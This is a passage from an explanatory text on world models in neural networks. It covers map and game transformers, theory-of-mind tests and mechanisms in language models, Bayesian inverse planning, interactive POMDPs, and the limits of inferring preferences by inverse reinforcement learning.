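A second kind of test compares the network's predictions after different histories, so it needs no access to activations. If two histories lead to the same state, the same continuations should be possible after both. For example, whether Ben moved the mug straight from the cupboard to the dishwasher or left it on the table first, the robot should expect the same results from opening each door once the mug is in the dishwasher. If two histories lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after one but not the other.

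Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to transformers trained to give directions on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence listed a taxi's starting point, its destination and its turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three did very well by the usual measures. Their next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and probes identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. On new trips, the first network gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

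The consistency tests gave much worse results. A score called compression measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same intersection when the destination is the same. A perfect map would score 1. The random-walk network scored 0.50, and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. In two different situations, some continuations should be allowed in one but not the other, and another score measures the share of these differences that the network reproduces. The random-walk network scored 1.00 on this, but the other two scored 0.20 and 0.24.

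The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The experimenters tested how the networks handled detours by randomly replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network, which was trained on many more unusual routes, still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the chance was 75%.

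Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks against an opponent that always chose the legal move that made the network assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. The networks trained on the largest collections of games normally made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but the opponent could force errors from all of them. It forced an illegal move from the network trained on 16 million human games in about 39% of games, and in 86% when games began with 60 random moves. A single illegal move is enough to fail this test, so failing it doesn't show that a network has no model of the board.

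### A good map and a lost driver

The taxi network's strange routes could come from a bad map, or from a good map and errors in tracking the taxi's position. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found strong evidence for the second explanation. From the activations, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the position represented in the network to a nearby intersection, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then produced the turn that was right for the new position, which it never did without the change.

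The network also represented how the intersections were connected. Given the network's activations and a legal turn, a probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time at places it hadn't seen in training. This is evidence of a transition model, whereas the Othello probes tested mainly for the current board.

The network makes mistakes because its representations of thousands of intersections overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the signal for a different intersection can dominate, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there. This happens most often on long rides when the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. Repeated detours also create such situations.

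Beckmann and colleagues argue that the compression score had a similar problem. They examined 146 pairs of routes in which both routes led to the same intersection. The network represented the taxi's final position correctly in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The score was therefore low because the network went wrong on the remaining journey, not because it failed to represent the two routes as ending in the same place.

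Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but it raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so it didn't fix everything. An engineer would need to know whether the map or the sense of position was at fault, even though either could get a passenger lost. In this case, training on more long trips might help.

The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In the first, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy and recovered only 23.5% of the connections. The earlier probe's 91% was an average over rides, so it could be high even if the network represented many rarely visited intersections badly.

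### Learning a new task

A network that has learned how a world works should need little data to learn a new task in the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test. They invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, train the network briefly on each, and examine its answers to new inputs. When the state can take a limited number of values and the answers are 0 or 1, they measure two things:

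- respecting the state: P(same answer | same state)
- distinguishing states: 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always output 0 would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. A network that represented the state should do well on both, even though the tasks are arbitrary.

Vafa and colleagues' main example is planetary motion. Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses gave very accurate predictions. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they trained it further on small tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states.

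The researchers then gave the model the true gravitational force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on more data and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predicted forces. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true state of each solar system, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

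A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but the numbers were not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Such models are trained on a lot of text about physics, so they may have learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied.

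*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the original failure to how the network received positions. The experimenters had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't reliably calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

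When Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep errors from growing, the network's predictions improved. Its internal representations depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's position and velocity.

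The network that saw more of the past also made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's method. But if a spacecraft fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would give the wrong path, while Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the test with new tasks, so they haven't shown that the network with accurate force representations would use them to solve a new problem.

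Poor performance on a new task doesn't prove that a network lacks the relevant information. On the Othello version of the test, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training had improved neither score. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. The trained network had evidently learned something reusable about the board, though it didn't rely on the board when learning arbitrary tasks from very few examples.

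### World models and collections of heuristics

Some researchers think that these networks learn a large collection of heuristics, or rules that work only in certain cases. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong described the Othello network this way, and Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how language models do arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to measurements. A model comparing 900 metres with 2 kilometres might consider the numbers and the units separately, without converting both distances to the same unit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues instead that Othello networks learn the structure of the game and don't just memorise patterns.

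The two views are partly compatible. A world model can take any form that lets an agent predict the results of its actions, so a complete enough set of rules could count as one. The Othello network might use many separate rules to work out the state of the board, and then use that state to choose a move.

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, which they took as evidence that the networks were using something cruder than the true state. The taxi network also represents intersections with the same exits similarly, but it can still tell them apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping helps, because if the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal. During training, a smaller version of the network learned which turns were legal, and roughly which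 way the destination lay, before it could reliably identify individual intersections. A crude rule may therefore be an early stage in learning a map.

There is now good evidence that some small networks represent the state and use it, and that their training data makes a large difference. Researchers still disagree about how much of a network's behaviour depends on such representations, and results for language models are mixed. All three tests require someone to specify the correct states or laws in advance. This is easy for a board game or a street map, but nobody has a complete list of the states a language model might need to represent when it works on the web or in someone's kitchen.

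## Models of what others believe

An agent with a theory of mind predicts people's actions from the beliefs and goals it attributes to them. For example, it predicts where Ana will go next from what she believes about the kitchen, whether or not her belief is true. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a model of such mental states as a second kind of world model. A physical world model represents things like the position and size of objects, while a mental one adds people's beliefs, intentions and emotions to the state. The two are connected because people form beliefs by looking at the physical world and change it by acting on those beliefs.

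### The false-belief test

Psychologists test for theory of mind with stories in which a character has a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983, and the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, followed in 1985. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child watching must say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, but children younger than about four usually choose the box, where the marble really is.

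The kitchen can provide the same test. Ana put the mug in the cupboard, and Ben moved it to the dishwasher while she was out. A robot that expects her to go to the dishwasher is tracking the world and ignoring her belief. A robot that expects her to go to the cupboard passes the test, but it may have learned only that Ana goes to the cupboard most mornings. To tell belief tracking from habit, an experimenter can change the story so that Ana watches Ben move the mug:

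| What the robot's prediction relies on | Ana is out when Ben moves the mug | Ana watches Ben move the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mug is | dishwasher | dishwasher |
| Ana's habit | cupboard | cupboard |
| Ana's belief | cupboard | dishwasher |

Only the robot that tracks Ana's belief gets both answers right. If the character is mistaken in every story, the test can't distinguish that robot from one that has learned a habit.

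### Inferring beliefs and goals from an action

Bayesian theory of mind treats the other person as an agent who observes part of the world, updates a belief, and then acts more or less rationally on that belief and a goal. This is a generative model, meaning a description of how the person's behaviour comes about. The observer sees only the behaviour and works backwards to the belief and the goal, a procedure called inverse planning:

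P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) P(b) P(g)

Here b is the person's belief, g is the goal and a is the action. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their total. The formula assumes that the belief and the goal are independent before the action.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) makes P(a | b, g), the probability that a person with belief b and goal g takes action a, proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's expected value given that belief and goal. The modeled person is therefore most likely to choose the best action but sometimes chooses a worse one. If one of two actions has a Q 2.2 higher than the other, the person chooses it 90% of the time.

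Suppose Ana wants either the mug or a bowl from the drawer, and the robot assigns each a probability of 0.5. It also assigns a probability of 0.8 that Ana believes the mug is in the cupboard. If she wants the mug and believes it is there, she will walk to the cupboard with probability 0.9; otherwise, she will do so with probability 0.1. Ana then walks to the cupboard.

| Ana wants | She believes the mug is | Probability before | Chance of walking to the cupboard | Product |
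|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mug | in the cupboard | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| the mug | somewhere else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| a bowl | in the cupboard | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| a bowl | somewhere else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.42. The probability that Ana wants the mug rises from 0.5 to 0.37 / 0.42, or about 0.88. The probability that she believes it is in the cupboard rises from 0.8 to 0.40 / 0.42, or about 0.95. If she had walked somewhere else, these probabilities would instead have fallen to 0.22 and 0.69.

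After the walk, the robot's estimate of Ana's belief depends on its estimate of her goal. If Ana mentions that she wanted a bowl, the robot's probability that she believes the mug is in the cupboard drops back to 0.8. Someone who wants a bowl is equally likely to walk to the cupboard whatever she believes about the mug, so Ana's walk was no evidence about that belief.

The answer also depends on which goals the robot considers. Suppose Ana might also want tea, which is in the cupboard too. The prior probabilities are 0.4 for the mug, 0.4 for the bowl and 0.2 for the tea, and she walks to the cupboard 90% of the time when she wants tea. The probability that she wants the mug is then only about 0.57. A robot that didn't include tea among her possible goals would be much too confident that she wants the mug.

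Other people's actions can also provide information about the physical world. Milch and Koller (2013) point out in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* that others often observe things a system can't. Ana's choices in the recordings often reflected where she had seen Ben put the mug, so when the robot sees her open the dishwasher, it should raise its probability that the mug is inside from 30% to 79%.

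### Beliefs about beliefs

Ben knows he moved the mug. Whether he tells Ana depends on whether he thinks she already knows, so the robot has to represent what Ben thinks Ana believes, which is a nested belief, to predict what he will do. Milch and Koller express nested beliefs as statements with probabilities, such as "Ana is at least 30% sure that Ben is at least 90% sure the mug is clean". Their method determines whether such a statement is true from what each person has observed. To make this manageable, they assume that everyone would have the same beliefs given the same observations and that only one person acts.

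The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define, allows every agent to act. It extends the state of an ordinary POMDP to include a model of the other agent. That model can be a simple rule, such as "Ben picks an action at random", or it can include beliefs and preferences of its own. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives a compact definition of the finite version, for an agent i and another agent j:

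- level 0: ISᵢ,₀ = S
- level l: ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁

S is the set of physical states, and Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of j at level l − 1 or below. A level-0 robot has beliefs only about the kitchen and treats Ben's actions as random disturbances. A level-1 robot also has beliefs about what a level-0 Ben believes and wants. A level-2 robot can consider what Ben believes about the robot.

Updating a belief takes more work than in the ordinary case. To predict how the kitchen will change, the robot first has to work out what Ben would do under each model of him. It then has to work out what Ben would see and how that would change his beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly read or alter another's mind, so the robot can change Ben's belief about the mug only by doing something he can observe.

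Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a game to illustrate the value of modelling the other agent. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100 points, and a player who opens the other door gains 10. A player can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which is heard from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the game resets the tiger's position at random.

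Suppose a player hears two growls from the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 if nobody opened a door between the growls, but only 0.85 if the other player did, because the first growl is then useless. On the last turn, opening the right-hand door is worthwhile only if this probability is above 0.9. A player that treats the other as a fixed 20% chance of disturbance estimates 0.95 in both cases and opens the door. If it instead models the other's beliefs, it can predict when the other is likely to open a door and check this by listening for a creak.

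The computation required grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving a problem of level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3, and each can be very hard to solve. The agent therefore has to stop at some level, and may fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply. If agents modelled each other without limit, each model would have to contain a model of itself, and exact solutions could not in general be computed.

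### Early claims about language models

Language models get much of their information about people from stories, and researchers first tested their theory of mind with stories. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) used forty false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them from scratch, so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

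Tomer Ullman had already challenged such results in 2023 by making small changes to the tasks. In one standard story, a woman finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had fooled her. It made the same kind of mistake as a robot that expects Ana to go to the cupboard after she has watched Ben move the mug. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests in 2024.

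These failures showed that the older models relied partly on the usual form of the story, but not that language models in general can't track beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models from five families. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that larger models in that study were more sensitive to what a character could know.

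In a later experiment, language models gave probabilities instead of a single answer. The experiment, published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adapts a study that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom ran with adults in 2007. People who know where an object has been moved tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 didn't show this bias. In every condition, it gave a probability of about 100% to the correct answer, the place where the character had reason to look, and 0% to the object's true location. GPT-4o was much less consistent, giving the correct answer about 77% when it was told where the object had gone but only 43% when it wasn't.

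GPT-5's answers fit the simplest stories very well, but they don't allow for a character guessing, forgetting or looking in several places. GPT-5 also did less well when it had to describe beliefs in more detail. *OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can state the beliefs in a story explicitly. On its false-belief stories, GPT-5 scored about 87 out of 100 for identifying the type of content in the beliefs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 91.

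### How models represent a character's belief

A model could answer correctly by using a shortcut, so some researchers have looked in models' activations for representations of others' beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. They asked models what Carla believes the cup contains.

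Experiments by Prakash and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B tags each character, object and drink according to whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the tags for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds the drink with matching tags. This gives it a pointer to the second drink, which it uses to fetch the word "coffee". They call these steps lookbacks.

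To test this, they wrote a second story in which the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activity at the end of the second prompt into the model while it was processing the first. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story but isn't the right answer to either question, so the copied activity must have carried something like "the first drink". When they copied it from layers after 56, the answer changed to "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the word.

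If a story says that Carla can see what Bob does, the model makes another tag that links the two characters. It uses this tag to fetch information about Bob's actions and add it to what Carla believes. This is a simple version of the step in Bayesian theory of mind where the person being modeled observes something and updates a belief.

Steele and colleagues studied how a model keeps a belief separate from the truth, using prompts such as one about a character who believes that a red cup is blue. They found a small part of the model's activity that controls which colour the model reports. A version of this part fitted to questions about beliefs kept 89% to 95% of its full effect on questions about reality. This part therefore acts as a general store for a value and doesn't determine whether the value is a belief or a fact.

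A different part of the model's activity, at the end of the question, determines whether it answers with the cup's true colour or the colour a character believes it to be. When Steele and colleagues copied this part from a prompt about a belief into another prompt, the model always switched from the true colour to the believed one. It never gave the colour from the prompt the activity was copied from. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, removing this part reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, which is good evidence that the model uses it in normal operation.

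In another set of prompts, the model has to work out what an observer believes after two characters paint the same object in turn and the observer sees only one of them. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, the answer about the observer's belief changed accordingly in about 99% of cases. Three models with 7 billion parameters could do this reliably, but models with 3 billion couldn't. The experiments covered only short prompts with one-word answers, and Steele and colleagues make no claim about whether the same mechanism helps a model predict what a person will do.

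Both studies suggest that the models look up a character's belief when they are asked about it. The kitchen robot instead keeps its belief about the mug up to date whether or not anyone asks. A model that looks up beliefs only when asked might never retrieve Ana's belief while helping her if nobody mentions what she thinks.

### Answering questions and acting

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to report what someone believes, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act on that knowledge. A model can do better at one than the other even in written tests. *SimpleToM* (2024) was the first dataset to test both with a large set of short everyday stories. For example, a story might involve Ana and a mug with a hidden crack. The model would have to say whether Ana knows about the crack, whether she will fill the mug or throw it away,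 and whether filling it would be reasonable.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on these stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The model therefore chose the wrong answer systematically, as it would if it expected people to act on facts they don't know.

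Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the problem was therefore that the model didn't use information it could retrieve. Combining the reminder with brief extra training on a related question raised accuracy to 69.7%. Showing the model the same related question and its answer as an example, without a reminder or training, gave 66.0% accuracy on behaviour but lowered its accuracy at judging whether an action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

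The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On SimpleToM, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across the three models. On OpenToM, another set of stories, it was at most 8.5 points. On DynToM, whose stories follow beliefs as they change over time, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the applied questions than on identifying mental states. The questions also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure only whether a model uses what it knows.

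*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act on beliefs in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table in a room that another agent can't enter, and the second agent might need to know that the bowl is there. Juneja and colleagues included a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the information, so failures are unlikely to come only from trouble with moving around or picking things up.

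None of seven leading models completed any task in the hard set in all three attempts, though on average they answered 45% of questions about other agents' knowledge correctly. On the less strict measure of individual attempts, Gemini Pro completed 6.7% of the hard tasks and answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of the tasks and answered 44.2% of the questions correctly.

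However, the hard tasks were generated mainly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions, and Gemini Flash also did better on the tasks than on the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. An agent can sometimes complete a task by sharing everything it knows, without working out who needs the information. These results show that a model can do better on the tasks than on the belief questions, or the reverse. They don't support a general rule that models know more about others than they can use.

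Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of a sample of failures to problems such as withheld information, messages to the wrong agent and plans that ignored what a partner could do. In the kitchen, a robot might correctly answer that Ana thinks the mug is in the cupboard, and still let her go there without telling her it isn't there. But such failures don't always mean that an agent lacks theory of mind. *ToMAS* (2026) cautions that teams can also fail because of poor communication rules or misused tools, and that capable models sometimes cooperate badly even when they lose nothing by helping.

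### Prompting and explicit inference

One way to improve a model's theory of mind is to give it better instructions. SimToM, for example, prompts the model to work out what a character knows before it answers from that character's point of view. Another way is to make the inference explicit and have a program combine the probabilities. AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build a Bayesian model for each question.

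AutoToM starts with the last event in the story and the few variables that seem necessary. The language model suggests possible values for each hidden variable, such as "Ana believes the mug is in the cupboard", and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as a goal, or includes an earlier event. It scores each version by

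U = −H − α · (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 for a 50–50 choice and 0 for certainty. The constant α sets the penalty for larger models. In the kitchen, Ana's walk reduces the entropy of the answer to "mug or bowl?" from 0.69 to 0.37. AutoToM would accept the variables needed to interpret her walk if the penalty for adding them was smaller than this reduction.

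Because this method rewards confidence rather than accuracy, AutoToM can become confident for the wrong reason if the language model's hypotheses don't include Ana wanting tea. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities or fails to add a variable that matters. Even so, with GPT-4o it averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 65.4% for SimToM. Models with hand-specified variables did slightly better, at 82.7%.

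LIRAS, a system by Ying and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a description and a series of pictures into a small simulation. This program represents the environment, the person's possible goals and what the person can see. A separate inference engine then calculates the probabilities. In one test, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and an observer must judge which trucks the student likes and where the student expects to find them.

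LIRAS's judgements about the student's beliefs correlated at 0.80 with people's judgements, compared with 0.52 for OpenAI's o3. For the student's desires, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.45. When Ying and colleagues kept the program but had the language model estimate the answers itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires. LIRAS's advantage therefore came mostly from the explicit calculation. On several puzzles about a player collecting keys and gems, o3 did about as well as LIRAS, but when each key could open more than one door, o3 scored 0.52 and LIRAS 0.75. These scores measure agreement with people, who may make mistakes themselves.

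*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, May 2026) relies more on fixed rules. A language model translates a story into events, and the system keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, believes and wants. One rule is that an event changes only the beliefs of those who observe it, and another is that a message changes only the beliefs of those who receive it. The system then checks which answer is consistent with the record.

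Qian and colleagues used the same five benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues. ToMi consists mainly of simple false-belief stories and BigToM of more varied everyday ones. MMToM-QA concerns people looking for things at home, MuMA-ToM has questions about whether people are trying to help or hinder each other, and Hi-ToM tests nested beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its two GPT-4o rows come from Zhang and colleagues. "Ledger" is a prompt that tells the model to list observations, beliefs, goals and actions before answering.

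| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o with AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 79.7 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with ledger | 85.7 | 98.3 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| UserHarness rules, no model | 100.0 | 6.8 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.6 |
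| GPT-5.4 with UserHarness | 100.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 95.9 | 86.8 | 95.6 |

Claude Opus had the best average, 95.9%. UserHarness also nearly eliminated the differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 50.7% to 92.3%, a few points behind much stronger models.

These results are less impressive because the rules alone, shown in the row without a language model, averaged 92.9% on the benchmarks other than BigToM, far above any model that answered directly. On BigToM the rules failed almost completely, and the ledger prompt did slightly better than UserHarness. Much of the improvement therefore came from rules that suit four of the benchmarks. Qian and colleagues refined the rules using the test stories, though not the answers, so the rules may fit patterns peculiar to these benchmarks. They conclude that some benchmarks may overstate how much theory of mind a model has.

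The clearest example is Hi-ToM, where every model scored between 86% and 88% with UserHarness, almost the same as the rules alone. Stronger models made no difference, so the remaining errors probably come from the rules or the benchmark. Letting models overrule the system's conclusions reduced accuracy, because they often rejected correct conclusions and missed mistakes.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger ones have come out since. At that level, a leading model could pass simple false-belief tests almost perfectly but made many mistakes when following several people's beliefs without help. Explicit records removed most of these mistakes in written stories.

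A robot has to produce such records from what it sees. Ying and colleagues tried to use AutoToM on their visual tests by first having a language model describe the pictures, but the descriptions were too inaccurate for this to work. UserHarness would face the same difficulty in the kitchen, because its rules can determine what Ana believes only after the robot has noticed whether she was looking when Ben moved the mug.

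## Models of what others want

A robot that knows what Ana believes can predict where she will look for her mug. To help her, it also has to know what she wants and how much she cares about it. If the mug is in the dishwasher and she only slightly prefers it to a glass, the robot can bring her a glass, but if she won't drink from anything else, it should wait until the mug is clean.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat the inverse problem as Bayesian inference in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the transition model and sees the states and actions, but not the rewards. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function and raises the probability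 of those that make the observed actions likely.

Inferring a reward function is more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. If Ben moved the mug from the cupboard to the dishwasher, a robot that copied Ana would still go to the cupboard, while a robot that had learned she wants the mug could go straight to the dishwasher. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found in experiments that policies computed from the inferred rewards could serve an agent's preferences better than the agent's own behaviour did.

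### From choice frequencies to values

To work backwards from actions to rewards, the learner needs a behavioural model, which describes how a person's actions depend on what they want. The most common one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It adds a number β to the rule that Ying and colleagues used, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q):

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

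Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The number β sets how reliably they pick the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose the mug and a glass both stand on the counter, and Ana takes the mug on 80 mornings out of 100. With two options, the sum in the formula cancels when the learner divides one probability by the other:

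Q(mug) − Q(glass) = (1/β) · ln(P(mug) / P(glass))

The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. If β is 1, the mug is worth about 1.39 more to Ana than the glass. A hundred mornings give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, which would put the difference between 0.94 and 1.99.

Observing more mornings would narrow this range, but the learner could still recover only the difference between the two options' values, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change Ana's choices. It also couldn't separate β from the size of that difference. If β is 2, the same choices imply a difference of 0.69. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat β as a further unknown with its own prior, and in this example only the priors could determine the scale of the difference.

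### Opposite preferences, identical behaviour

In the formula, β can also be negative. If β = −1 and Ana chooses the mug 80 times out of 100, then she values the glass 1.39 more than the mug and tends to choose what she likes less. Although this sounds absurd, we can't rule it out from her choices alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function R into a policy a planner, p. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any planner p, there is an opposite planner −p that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

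(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If Ana's behaviour fits a competent planner who wants the mug, it also fits a perverse planner who wants to avoid the mug but always pursues the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations predict the same action in every situation, so the robot couldn't learn which is right by watching Ana in more kitchens. Any other reward function also fits if the robot assumes that Ana's planner ignores her rewards and always produces her usual behaviour.

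When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Turning the competent explanation into the perverse one takes little more than two minus signs, so the programs are about equally long. Some useless explanations may be shorter than the true one. For example, the robot could suppose that Ana gets a point for doing whatever she does, which requires only a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to specify her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for something.

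This last part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The argument about minus signs holds in any language where negation is easy to express.

A learner therefore has to start with assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, such as the requirement that β be positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest that people can judge each other's wishes because they share them. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is another action, and the robot has to assume that she is trying to answer truthfully. The theorem shows that successful preference learning depends on assumptions that behaviour alone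 can't confirm, though it doesn't show that preference learning fails in practice.

### False beliefs and temptation

Noisy rationality rules out the perverse planner, but it treats every mistake as random. People also make systematic mistakes, and these can mislead a learner however much data it has. Suppose Ben puts the mug in the dishwasher most mornings. Ana looks in the cupboard, doesn't find it and takes a glass because she is late. A learner that assumes she knows where the mug is will conclude that she prefers the glass, and will become more confident each time this happens.

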